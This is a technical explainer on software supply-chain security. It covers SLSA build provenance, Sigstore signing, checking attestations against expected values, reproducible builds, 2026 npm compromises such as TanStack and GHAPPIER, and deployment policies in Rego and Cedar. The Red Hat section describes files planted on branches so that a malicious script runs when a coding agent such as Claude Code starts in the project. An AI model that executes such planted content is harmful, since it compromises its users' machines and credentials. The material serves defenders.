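Companies can also make changes easier to review instead of removing the reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience who had encountered AI-written pull requests. The safeguards they proposed included limiting the review queue, providing evidence suited to each change's risks, sending changes to the people who own the code, and containing the spread of generated changes. At the payments company, the agent could have put the library upgrade in a separate pull request from the three edited files. Ben could then have asked why the test fix needed a new library version.

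## Producing and checking build attestations

After the platform accepts commit 41ab, the builder creates an image from it and issues build provenance that links the image to the commit. This provenance offers protection only if someone compares it with what it should contain.

### The statement, the provenance and the envelope

The payments company builds its images with GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. A build attestation for its new image might contain the following, with long identifiers shortened:

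```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "payments-image",
    "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c…" }
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GitHub Actions workflow v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "payments-co/payments",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main",
        "workflow": "release.yml"
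      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "payments-co/payments@refs/heads/main",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "41ab…" }
      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "github-hosted" },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-8812",
        "finishedOn": "2026-10-13T14:05:00Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outer fields follow the format of in-toto, an open framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. The `subject` is what the statement is about. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* says that verifiers match it only by digest, so the name is just a label. A subject may list several digests computed with different hash algorithms, and a match on any one is enough. A verifier should therefore accept only strong algorithms such as SHA-256. With the older MD5 algorithm, an attacker can prepare a harmless file and a malicious one that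 share a digest, then swap them.

The `predicate` is the claim, and the `predicateType` shows how to read it. Predicates of other types can carry test results, reviews or, as Kainan and Hershman propose, records of agent sessions.

The predicate here is SLSA build provenance. Its first half describes the inputs:

- `buildType` identifies the kind of build, which determines what the parameters mean.
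- `externalParameters` holds everything that someone outside the builder could choose. Here that is the repository, the branch and the workflow, a file of build instructions. SLSA treats these values as untrusted, so the verifier has to check them.
- `resolvedDependencies` lists what the build fetched, including the exact commit, since the branch can move.

The second half describes this run. The `builder` is the platform that the verifier has to trust, `invocationId` helps an investigator find the logs, and `finishedOn` gives the time the run finished.

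Two of these fields, the dependency list and the commit, can mislead an auditor. Even at SLSA's highest build level, the dependency list is only "best effort", so it may not include the library that Ada's agent upgraded. A software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the components in a piece of software, is a better place to look. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* that provenance may record the commit that started a workflow, even if the workflow then changed the source and built from a new commit. The payments workflow shouldn't edit its own source code, because Ben's approval and the image may then refer to different commits.

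So far the statement is unsigned text. DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope, wraps it in an envelope with three parts: the statement, a label for its type and a signature. The signature covers both of the other parts, joined in this form, as Sigstore's *package dsse* documents:

```
"DSSEv1" + length of type + type + length of payload + payload
```

The payload is the statement. Signing the type along with it stops an attacker from passing off one kind of signed document as another, and the lengths determine where each part ends. DSSE also signs the exact bytes, so the verifier doesn't have to convert the text to a standard form first, which two programs might do differently. These protections still depend on correct software. Docker's *CVE-2026-48758* describes a flaw in a JavaScript signing library that let someone change the type after signing without invalidating the signature.

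### Signing with Sigstore

A builder can use the signing service Sigstore, whose keys are valid for only a few minutes, to avoid depending on a permanent key that a thief could copy. Signing the payments image takes four steps, each of which requires trusting a different party.

1. GitHub gives the running build job a short-lived token that identifies its repository, workflow and branch. The verifier trusts GitHub to describe the job correctly.
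2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the job's identity. The verifier trusts Fulcio not to issue certificates to impostors.
3. The job signs the envelope and discards the private key. The verifier trusts everything that runs inside the job.
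4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signing. The verifier trusts the log's operator not to delete or backdate entries, which outsiders can help to check because the log is public.

The third step is the weakest because a build runs a lot of code that the company didn't write. A malicious library could use the job's token to obtain a certificate in the name of the payments workflow. Attackers stole a token from a build job this way in May 2026, when they published malicious versions of the TanStack packages.

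The log makes secret signing difficult, although it can't prevent such a theft. If the company watches the log for its workflow's name, it can notice a signature that doesn't match any release. But the log also makes the repository's name public. Where that is unacceptable, SLSA suggests a timestamping service instead.

The log doesn't record where a file is distributed. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that someone can upload the same signed file to two registries, and the signatures will be identical. SLSA recommends keeping the attestation in the registry alongside the image and logging only its digest and a pointer to it.

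### What an attacker must do at each Build Level

SLSA's Build Levels grade provenance by how hard it is to fake. They are separate from the source levels, which cover how a commit was accepted.

| Build Level | What the builder does | What an attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Produces provenance, which may be unsigned | Write a false provenance file |
| 2 | Runs on hosted infrastructure and signs the provenance | Interfere with the build while it runs |
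| 3 | Also isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of its reach | Exploit a flaw in the builder, or have an administrator's access to it |

Level 1 is mainly useful against mistakes. If someone accidentally releases an image built from a commit that never reached the shared repository, the provenance will show it. At Level 2, the signed provenance also exposes an image that someone swapped after the build. But anyone who can influence the build may still be able to get false provenance signed. SLSA says such an attack "may be easy to perform", and that Level 2 mainly deters people with something to lose, such as employees.

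Level 3 closes that gap with five isolation rules:

- A build can't reach the builder's secrets, including the key that signs provenance.
- Two builds running at the same time can't affect each other.
- Every build starts in a fresh environment, so an earlier one can't leave anything behind.
- A build can't plant false entries in a cache, a store of saved files that later builds reuse.
- The builder offers no way to influence a build remotely unless the provenance records it.

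The builder's control system must also generate or verify every field that the level requires, except the subject, which the build steps may supply. This exception gives an attacker little, because build steps can always copy a ready-made file to the output, and it would then be accurate to list that file as the build's product.

Level 3 doesn't make the build instructions safe. Suppose Ada's agent had also edited `release.yml` to download and run a program from the internet. The builder would have followed the new instructions, and the provenance would still have been accurate. The company therefore has to review changes to build instructions at least as carefully as changes to the payments code.

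According to SLSA's maintainers, the provenance built into npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, reaches Level 2. On GitHub, a team can reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, but this requires trusting whoever controls the shared workflow. The payments company could keep such a workflow in a separate repository that only its security team can change, so neither Ada nor her agent could alter how the image is signed.

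### Hosted and self-run builders

A company can also run its own builder. SLSA's definition of "hosted" includes dedicated infrastructure, so a company's own build service can reach Level 2 or 3, while a developer's laptop can't get past Level 1. The company has to provide the isolation itself, which is hard to do well. It also has to trust its own administrators, since Level 3 doesn't protect against a malicious insider who runs the builder. Using an outside provider doesn't remove that risk, but the insider would have to work for the provider.

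Many companies mix the two by letting GitHub schedule the builds but running them on their own machines, called self-hosted runners. In SLSA's guidance, the requirements apply to whatever contributes to the provenance. The runner is exempt if GitHub alone generates the provenance, but both GitHub and the runner must meet the requirements if the runner receives credentials to sign it, as in the Sigstore steps above. In that case, a runner that keeps files from one build to the next would fail Level 3.

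For the payments company, a hosted builder is probably the better choice unless the build needs special hardware or access to a private network. If the company uses its own runners, their provenance should carry a different builder identifier, so that a verifier can trust GitHub's machines without trusting the company's.

### Checking provenance against expected values

Before checking anything, the verifier needs a list of trusted builders that gives the accepted signing identity and the highest trusted level for each. The verifier can treat a builder that claims Level 3 as Level 2. The verifier then compares the attestation with the values it expects for this image.

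| Check | Expected for the payments image | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid, with a certificate from Sigstore | Provenance that someone forged or edited |
| Subject | The digest the verifier computes from the image | Genuine provenance for a different image |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 | A different kind of statement |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted machines | A build on an attacker's machine |
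| Repository | payments-co/payments | A build from an attacker's copy of the code |
| Build type, workflow and branch | GitHub Actions, `release.yml`, main | Unapproved instructions or unreviewed code |
| Other parameters | None | An option that changes what the build does |

The verifier should also compare the certificate with these values, since the statement is only text that the signer supplied. An attacker can get a genuine certificate for their own workflow and use it to sign a statement that names the payments repository. The signature would be valid, but the certificate would identify the attacker's workflow. If the company adopts a shared workflow, the certificate's main identity will be the repository that holds that workflow, and the source repository will be in a separate field.

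Some teams skip the comparison and check only that a valid attestation exists. An attacker with a leaked password for the company's registry can pass this check without forging anything. They copy the payments code into their own repository, add a program that steals card numbers, and build it with GitHub Actions. GitHub and Sigstore work as intended, so the malicious image gets a genuine certificate, a log entry and provenance that matches its digest. The provenance lists the expected builder but the wrong repository.

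*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured how much this weakness matters. pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release if it has weaker evidence than an earlier one. The rule ranks the kind of evidence but doesn't check which repository it came from. In a reconstruction of 12 attacks with stolen credentials, the rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases. With the access they already had, the attackers could have gotten 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding evidence. For 13 of them, provenance from the attacker's own repository would have been enough.

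Comparing too much of the signing identity causes false alarms. Santos-Grueiro also tested a rule that raised an alert whenever any part of that identity changed. It flagged 75.8% of the 165 packages with at least two releases signed through short-lived certificates. Most of the alerts were harmless and arose because the certificate includes the branch or release tag, which often changes with each version. When the rule ignored that part, it flagged 13.9%. The payments company can still require the main branch for its own software, because it always releases from there. For other people's packages, it would do better to require a specific repository and workflow but accept any release tag.

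Teams can make the parameters easier to check by using fewer of them. If the provenance listed every command the build ran, the expected values would change constantly. SLSA recommends putting the commands in a file in the repository, so the verifier only has to check the repository.

The list of expected values also needs protection, because an attacker who can add their own repository to it doesn't need to forge provenance. SLSA recommends two-party review for changes to the list. The company can keep the list with its other policy code and have the deployment gate compare attestations against it. A registry can also check attestations as they arrive. PyPI (2024), the main registry for Python packages, announced it would do this. Such checks protect everyone who downloads from the registry unless someone compromises the registry itself, so the gate should repeat them.

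Even the full comparison is reliable only if the attacker can't run code inside the legitimate workflow. In the TanStack attack, the attacker could, and the attestations had the correct builder, repository and workflow.

### Verification summaries

A large company can have one service check an image's attestations and sign the result in a verification summary attestation, so that every machine that starts the image doesn't have to fetch and compare several attestations itself. A deployment gate then has to check only the summary. The summary identifies the image, the policy and the service that applied it, and gives the result and the level reached. It can also list the number of the image's dependencies at each level.

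Summaries are also useful for sharing evidence with outsiders. The payments company could show a bank that its image met Level 3 without revealing its repositories, suppliers or build instructions. The bank would have to trust whoever signed the summary, so one signed by an independent assessor would be more convincing than one signed by the company.

Checking only that a summary exists is not enough here too, because a validly signed summary can record that an image failed the policy. The gate has to confirm that the result is "PASSED", that the level is high enough, that the digest matches, and that the summary applies to the place from which the gate fetched the image. It should also check the policy's version, because a summary from last year may reflect weaker rules.

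### Rebuilding the software independently

None of these checks can detect a compromised builder that signs false provenance, but a second builder can if the build is reproducible. A reproducible build always gives bit-for-bit identical output from the same inputs. If the company rebuilds commit 41ab on separate infrastructure and gets an image with the same digest, 9f2c, an attacker could have tampered with the build only by compromising both builders in the same way.

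The two builders have to be independent, since builders that run the same software may share its flaws. Rebuilding also can't detect malicious source code. And because the payments code is private, the company would have to pay for a second builder itself or show its code to somebody else.

Outsiders often can't reproduce published software. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries, using only public information and no human help. They counted a rebuild as a match if it differed from the published package only in packaging details or in a short list of files and fields that don't affect how the code runs. The table below shows the results for packages without provenance. The last column is the product of the other two.

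| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matched overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

These figures overstate how well the registries do, because the sample left out packages that didn't link to a public repository. Packages with provenance did better. On npm, 72.4% of their rebuilds finished, and 73.2% of those matched. But this was mostly because projects that publish provenance also tend to have tidier builds. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the provenance, using it raised the overall success rate by at most 3.6 percentage points.

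A mismatch usually has a harmless cause. Solarin and colleagues examined 134 packages that didn't match exactly and traced most of the differences to three causes: newer versions of build tools or libraries, files that the original workflow generated, and changes it made to the source. A gate that blocked every mismatch would therefore mostly block legitimate releases. Unlike these researchers, the payments company controls its own build. It can fix the version of every tool and library, confirm that repeated builds agree, and only then treat a difference as a reason to block a release.

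Relying on an outside service doesn't yet work for all open-source packages. Google's OSS Rebuild, which rebuilds popular packages and publishes attestations of the results, verified 26% of 600 packages in the same study, compared with 55% for the researchers' own tool. In 39% of cases, neither tool could verify the package.

### How many packages have attestations, and who checks them

Adoption figures vary widely because they measure different things. Solarin and colleagues found attestations on the latest version of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, but their count includes huge numbers of unmaintained packages. Among npm packages with at least four releases since April 2024, Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a random selection. PyPI (2025) reported attestations on 17% of the year's uploads. The figures for active packages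 are more relevant to a team choosing libraries, though many of those packages also lack attestations.

Much of the growth has come from making attestations automatic. PyPI and npm support trusted publishing, in which a registered build workflow uploads releases with a short-lived token instead of a maintainer's password. According to Sigstore, PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations by default. By the end of 2025, more than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing.

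There is less evidence on how often anyone checks attestations, and the evidence on agents is discouraging. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked AI assistants to install six research programs across 1,920 trials. Some copies of the programs came with signatures, attestations or an SBOM, and some had signatures or attestations from the wrong issuer. The assistants opened this evidence in nine trials and never ran a command to verify it. Requiring approval for each command didn't help, and neither did spending more. In a smaller supplementary test, the most capable model cost about $1 per trial and verified nothing.

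The trials may understate how often agents would check attestations in ordinary work. The assistants installed the programs from local copies of the source code, where checking a signature is less natural than for a download, and they were asked to install the software, not to assess it. Still, a company can't count on an agent to notice a forged attestation on its own. Shan concludes that the harness has to verify attestations, which seems right, since an ordinary program can make the same comparison every time.

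Agents rarely write such checks into build systems either. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) searched 9,659 changes that agents made to release and build automation files and found a signature verifier in only 23. Seven of those changes added verification, and none removed or disabled it. The number is probably low because few projects verify signatures, although some may do so in files the agents didn't touch.

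So Ada's agent probably didn't check where the new version came from when it upgraded the library. The company could have its harness and builder compare each library's provenance with expected values before installing it, but many libraries have no provenance. It could instead require provenance only for packages that have published it before, as pnpm's rule does, but this can block legitimate releases. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the rule blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, and 14 of those failures came from one legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The company would need a way to allow such a release, preferably by approving that exact version and continuing to check the rest.

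## Malicious releases that carried valid attestations

In 2026, attackers repeatedly published malicious versions of legitimate npm packages with provenance attestations that were validly signed and true. The attackers could do this because of how npm decides who may publish.

With trusted publishing, npm accepts a release if the build job's short-lived token matches values that the project has registered. These are the account name, the repository and the workflow filename (GitHub, 2025). The project can also name a GitHub environment, a group of settings with its own access rules. If the repository and package are both public, npm adds provenance automatically. Permission to publish and provenance therefore depend on the same token, so an attacker who obtains it gets both.

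### The TanStack attack

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On May 11, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. When someone installed one, its code stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and SSH keys, and tried to republish the victim's own packages with the same malicious code. According to SLSA's maintainers, it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath.

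TanStack's *Postmortem* reports that the attack started with a pull request. One of TanStack's workflows ran outsiders' code before anyone had reviewed it, to measure how each pull request affected the size of the libraries. The attacker's code put altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. Two minutes later, the attacker emptied and closed the pull request, but the files stayed in the cache. The postmortem also reports that the attacker stole no npm tokens and didn't modify the release workflow.

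About eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated, legitimate change, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache, and the attacker's code ran inside the release build. The code read the job's token from the machine's memory and used it to upload packages directly to npm.

The provenance correctly named GitHub's hosted builder and TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. Evidence of source review wouldn't have exposed the attack either, because the commit that started the build was legitimate. The failure was in isolation, since unreviewed code from one build could influence another and code inside the release build could reach the token.

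Both release runs failed. The attacker's code broke the tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, yet new versions still appeared on npm. The usual verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. SLSA's maintainers argue that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes and could have cut the exposure by hours.

TanStack's timeline supports the first claim better than the second. The first run ended eight seconds after its packages reached npm, about half an hour before an outside researcher reported them. An immediate alert would have come more than five minutes before the second batch, enough time for an automatic block but probably not for a person to intervene. Removing the packages accounted for much of the remaining delay. npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had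 to ask npm's staff to do it.

TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and says it was lucky that the attack broke the tests. A more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that the team has since turned off its build caches and removed the trigger that let outsiders' code run with the project's privileges.

Quick detection didn't protect everyone who had installed the packages. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, traces a later ransom incident to the attack. The security firm Mandiant investigated and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users.

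### The dispute over TanStack's build level

Several reports said that the malicious packages had valid Level 3 provenance, which would mean that SLSA's highest build level had failed to stop the attack. The claim is plausible because the signatures were valid, the builder was GitHub's hosted service, and projects can reach Level 3 on that service.

SLSA's maintainers reply that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. They say the attack broke three of Level 3's isolation rules, and that a builder enforcing those rules would have blocked this route.

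The builder did not meet SLSA Build Level 3, because one build poisoned another's cache. Provenance doesn't include its own SLSA level, and a valid signature can't show that the builder kept builds isolated from each other.

Their claim that a Level 3 builder would have blocked the attack is less reassuring, because a builder that allows cache poisoning isn't at Level 3 by definition. That leaves open whether TanStack could have used such a builder in May. GitHub's path to Level 3 was a shared workflow that keeps signing separate from the build, which would probably have kept the token out of the attacker's reach. But outsiders could still trigger some runs that GitHub allowed to write to the cache that release builds used. If the build had restored that cache, the attacker's files could have altered the packages during the build, and the signing step would have issued valid provenance for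 the result. TanStack would probably have needed to stop using the cache as well.

Users of the packages couldn't easily have acted on the distinction either. A company that required Level 3 would have rejected the malicious TanStack versions, but also every legitimate package that relied on npm's built-in provenance.

### Stolen accounts and open workflows

On June 1, an attacker published malicious versions of more than 30 packages under Red Hat's name. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports preliminary findings that someone used a compromised GitHub account to push unauthorized commits. Red Hat removed the malicious versions and said it hadn't released its Hybrid Cloud Console, which uses the packages, during the attack.

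BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how the attacker got from the GitHub account to npm. Red Hat's main branch accepted only reviewed changes, so the attacker created temporary branches, some of which existed for about a second. Each contained a new release workflow with the filename that npm expected. npm checked the filename but not the branch or the file's contents, so it accepted the packages.

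The provenance for one of these packages correctly named its branch, `oidc-61fff775`, so a verifier that accepted only the main branch would have rejected the package. Red Hat could also have prevented the upload by registering a GitHub environment that only its release branch could use. BoostSecurity infers that it hadn't, because uploads from arbitrary branches succeeded. The restriction is optional, as it is on PyPI.

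Security researcher Adnan Khan told BoostSecurity that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs are personal access tokens, which programs use in place of a GitHub password. Khan's comparison is a little harsh, since the Red Hat attack left a permanent public record that an upload with a stolen npm token might not have left, although the record is only useful if somebody checks it.

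Later that day, the attacker planted files on other branches. These files would run a malicious script when a developer opened the project in VS Code or started a coding agent such as Claude Code in it. Removing packages from npm doesn't stop this part of the attack. A company whose agents check out branches automatically could run the script without anyone opening the project.

In July, attackers compromised the AsyncAPI project through an unsafe pull request workflow like TanStack's. According to Microsoft (2026), the workflow exposed a bot's access token, which the attackers used to push commits to branches that trigger automatic publishing. The resulting packages had valid provenance that pointed to unauthorized commits.

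The August attack on OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a tool that generates code for calling web services, didn't require a stolen credential. Sharma (2026) found in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* that anyone could start a release by commenting "npm publish" on a pull request. The workflow then fetched the code in that pull request, installed its dependencies and published the result under the project's identity. An outsider opened two pull requests and posted the comment, which led to the release of ten malicious versions. Corgea (2026) reports that the maintainer later publicly confirmed the cause.

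Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported that all ten malicious versions had valid provenance. Checking the branch probably wouldn't have helped in this case, because GitHub runs comment-triggered workflows from the default branch even if they then fetch code from elsewhere. Sharma found no reviewed source release that matched the malicious versions, so a verifier that required one could have rejected them.

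The September attack, which the security firm CloudSEK named GHAPPIER, was simpler because the attacker could push directly to the main branch. The target was dforge-mcp, a package that connects AI models to outside tools. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker used a maintainer's account to change the release workflow to run on any push to main, then made it publish without human involvement. A malicious version was the latest release for almost 36 minutes.

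CloudSEK couldn't establish how the attacker got access, but suspects an infected developer machine. It found no evidence that the attack had compromised any organization, and the maintainer hadn't issued an advisory by the time of its report. The provenance was accurate and named the attacker's own commit. A verifier could have caught this release by requiring evidence that a second person had reviewed the commit, but a project that allows direct pushes can't provide that evidence for its legitimate releases either.

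### Recycled names and missing provenance

In October, a weakness in trusted publishing itself became public. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that npm identified repositories by name instead of by permanent ID, which is dangerous because a name can pass to a new owner. GitHub (2026) had described the same problem for cloud services in April. If an organization gave up its name, a new owner could obtain tokens that looked like the old ones. GitHub began including permanent IDs in the tokens of new repositories that month.

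Bloom Security, which discovered the npm flaw, found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million combined downloads. GitHub fixed the flaw on October 2, almost four months after Bloom reported it. A malicious package published through the flaw would presumably have had provenance with the expected repository name, so it would have passed a check that compared names.

Bloom also found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells protection against this kind of risk, but even a fraction of those numbers would be too many for people to check by hand.

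*Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) uses a different kind of attack, the compromise of the popular web request package Axios, to argue that verified build identities don't protect against an attacker who manipulates a maintainer. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's npm session can publish without going through the project's build system, so the release won't have the project's usual build provenance. If earlier releases had it, its absence is a warning sign. pnpm's rule against weaker evidence checks for this, but it would have missed the TanStack, Red Hat, OpenAPI React Query Codegen and GHAPPIER releases because their provenance was genuine.

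### What GitHub and npm changed

*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes how GitHub, which owns npm, has tightened security on both services since the spring. Two of the changes address the TanStack route, and both are on by default. Since June 18, GitHub's standard tool for fetching code into a build has blocked code from outsiders' pull requests in two commonly exploited types of workflow, according to The Hacker News (2026). Later that month, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that workflows that outsiders can trigger can no longer write to the main branch's cache.

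Neither change stopped the August attack. The first doesn't cover workflows that start from a comment, and the second didn't help because the attacker didn't need the cache. The changes also don't stop an attacker who can push to the repository, as in the Red Hat and GHAPPIER attacks.

Staged publishing would help in more of these cases. It makes npm hold each new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. A workflow can then prepare a release but can't publish it alone. BoostSecurity says this would have stopped the Red Hat uploads. It would probably have stopped TanStack's too, if the maintainers had noticed that they hadn't planned those releases. Since September, maintainers can't approve a version until npm has scanned it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

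However, maintainers have to turn on staged publishing. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that the strongest protections are optional and the automatic ones are more moderate.

Version 12 of npm no longer runs packages' installation scripts by default. This would probably have stopped the TanStack and Red Hat code from running on installation, but not GHAPPIER, which ran when someone started the program.

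Other changes add delays. Dependabot now waits three days before proposing a new version. npm makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after an email address change or a login with a recovery code. Some developers quoted by InfoQ consider such delays a poor substitute for better detection. Others reply that a delay works against unfamiliar attacks and gives malware scanners time to examine a release.

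These incidents support waiting before adopting a new version. Outsiders reported the TanStack and August releases on the day they appeared, the Red Hat attack became public the same day, and the GHAPPIER version stopped being the latest release within an hour. But delays hold back urgent security fixes, and they work only if somebody else examines the new version first.

InfoQ also describes a long-running demand for npm to support signatures by a package's author, as Linux distributions have done for their own packages since the 1990s. The TanStack attacker could not have used a signing key that never entered the build system. Such a key would be less useful against someone who controls a maintainer's computer, as CloudSEK suspects happened in the GHAPPIER case.

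### Checks that would have caught each release

If Ada's agent had upgraded to one of the malicious TanStack versions on the evening of May 11, the payments company could have compared the provenance with all of its expected values and found nothing wrong. A three-day delay would probably have protected it. Dependabot's delay doesn't apply when an agent installs a package itself, so the company should set its own delay, with a way to approve urgent fixes.

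If the company also publishes packages, it should restrict publishing to its release branch and keep the publishing token away from the job that installs libraries. It should also set an alert for any package that appears on npm from a failed run. CloudSEK recommends a second alert for changes to a release workflow's triggers. In the GHAPPIER attack, that change came 14 minutes before the workflow could publish.

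Checking for a valid signature and the expected builder would not have distinguished any of the releases below from a legitimate one. The last row describes what an attacker could have done with the renaming flaw.

| Incident | What the provenance truthfully stated | Further checks that would have passed | Checks that would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | The project's repository, release workflow and main branch | Repository, workflow and branch | Success of the build run; an independent rebuild from the named commit |
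| Red Hat | The project's repository and a temporary branch | Repository and workflow filename | Branch |
| OpenAPI React Query Codegen | The project's repository and release workflow | Repository and workflow; probably branch | A match with a reviewed source release |
| GHAPPIER | The project's repository and the attacker's commit | Repository, workflow and branch | Evidence that a second person had reviewed the commit |
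| Renaming flaw | A repository with the expected name | Repository name | The repository's permanent ID |

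## Writing policy as code and enforcing it

The checks that would have caught those malicious releases protect the payments company only if it applies them to every change. Someone therefore has to write them as rules, choose where to enforce them and keep them working.

### How a policy engine reaches a decision

Open Policy Agent (OPA), a free general-purpose engine, computes a decision from input, reference data and rules. The input describes one case, such as an image that someone wants to deploy. The reference data holds facts that apply to many cases, such as a list of approved builders. The rules combine the two and are written in OPA's own language, Rego. According to Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*, a decision can be any structured data, so a rule can return the reasons for a refusal as well as a yes or no.

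As Kainan and Hershman note, the engine doesn't create the fields it compares. Another program has to fetch the image's attestations, verify the signatures and copy the relevant fields into the input. If that program copies a builder's name without checking who signed the statement, a forged one can satisfy even a well-written rule.

Because the rules are separate from the services they govern, the security team can change them without redeploying the payments code. The separation also makes the company dependent on the upkeep of the policy engine, Open Policy Agent (OPA). Some of OPA's maintainers have moved from Styra, which started the project, to Apple, but the project reports no change to its governance or license.

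### A policy for the payments service

The policy below allows a deployment only if an approved builder made the image, a person other than the requester approved the exact commit, and the change did not modify protected files. To keep the example short, we assume the company deploys each merged change separately.

```
package payments.deploy

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.builder in data.approved_builders
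    human_approved
    not touches_protected
}

human_approved if {
    some review in input.reviews
    review.commit == input.commit
    review.user in data.human_reviewers
    review.user != input.requester
}

touches_protected if {
    some file in input.changed_files
    some folder in data.protected_paths
    startswith(file, folder)
}
```

All the lines inside a pair of braces must hold for the rule to apply, and `some` searches a list for an item that fits the lines below it. The reference data lists GitHub's hosted machines as the only approved builder, the members of the payments team as reviewers, and two protected folders, which hold the build instructions and the policy itself. Ada is the requester in all five of these invented changes:

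| Change | Builder | Who approved the commit | Changed files in the input | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's fix | GitHub-hosted | Ben | Three edited files and the list of library versions | Allow |
| The same fix, built on Ada's laptop | Laptop | Ben | The same | Deny |
| The same fix, with only an agent's approval | GitHub-hosted | Copilot | The same | Deny |
| A fix that also edits `release.yml` | GitHub-hosted | Ben | The same, plus `release.yml` | Deny |
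| A fix that also edits `release.yml`, after the program that lists changed files has crashed | GitHub-hosted | Ben | The field is missing | Allow |

The last decision is wrong. In Rego, an expression that refers to a missing field is undefined, which is neither true nor false. Without a list of files, `touches_protected` is undefined, and `not` turns that into true. The `default` line doesn't help, because it applies only when the conditions for `allow` fail, and here they all hold.

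The same thing happens if the list of protected folders fails to load. But if the list of approved builders fails to load, the policy blocks everything. Rules that look for something permitted tend to fail safely, while rules that look for something forbidden tend to let changes through. Two more lines inside `allow` repair this policy:

```
    count(input.changed_files) > 0
    count(data.protected_paths) > 0
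```

The policy now denies the fifth change, and the other four decisions stay the same. It still requires only one approval, so it would have to count two different people to meet SLSA's two-party rule.

### Rego and Cedar

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a narrower purpose. It answers whether a given user or program may take a given action on a given resource, in a given context. Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids. A Cedar version of the payments policy might be:

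```
permit (principal, action == Action::"deploy", resource)
when { context.builder == "github-hosted" && context.humanApproved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"deploy", resource)
when { context.touchesProtected };
```

The Cedar version is shorter because it leaves part of the policy to ordinary code. Cedar has no loops, so a rule can't test each changed file. Instead, the program that calls Cedar has to work out whether the change touches a protected file and pass in the answer. Rego can search lists, define functions and contact other services while it evaluates a rule. Cedar's limits, which also rule out reading files and using the network, ensure that its policies always finish and have no side effects.

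Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. In Rego, the policy author has to add this behavior with a `default` line. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends the line for access control, because without it a request with a missing field can produce no value.

Cedar also settles conflicts between rules in advance. If one rule permits a request and another forbids it, Cedar denies the request. AWS has proved that the order in which Cedar evaluates the rules doesn't change this. In Rego, the author has to decide how rules combine. Two `allow` rules can't conflict, since either one is enough, but rules that compute other values can. If one rule rates documentation changes as "low" risk and another rates agents' changes as "high" risk, OPA stops with an error when an agent edits the documentation. Open Policy Agent's *eval_conflict_error* warns that such a conflict may not surface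 for months or even years.

When a Cedar rule causes an error, Cedar skips it and decides using the remaining rules. According to Cedar's documentation, the designers considered denying the request instead but worried that one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could suddenly block everything. Skipping is safe for a faulty `permit` rule, but skipping a faulty `forbid` rule can allow a request that should be blocked. If `touchesProtected` is missing from the request, Cedar skips the second rule above and the first one wrongly lets the image through, as the Rego policy did.

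Cedar has a better remedy, though, which is a validator that checks the rules against a schema the team writes to list the fields a request contains. According to Cedar's security guide, rules that pass don't cause errors on requests that fit the schema. The company would still have to reject requests that don't fit, and its gate should refuse any deployment for which Cedar reports an error.

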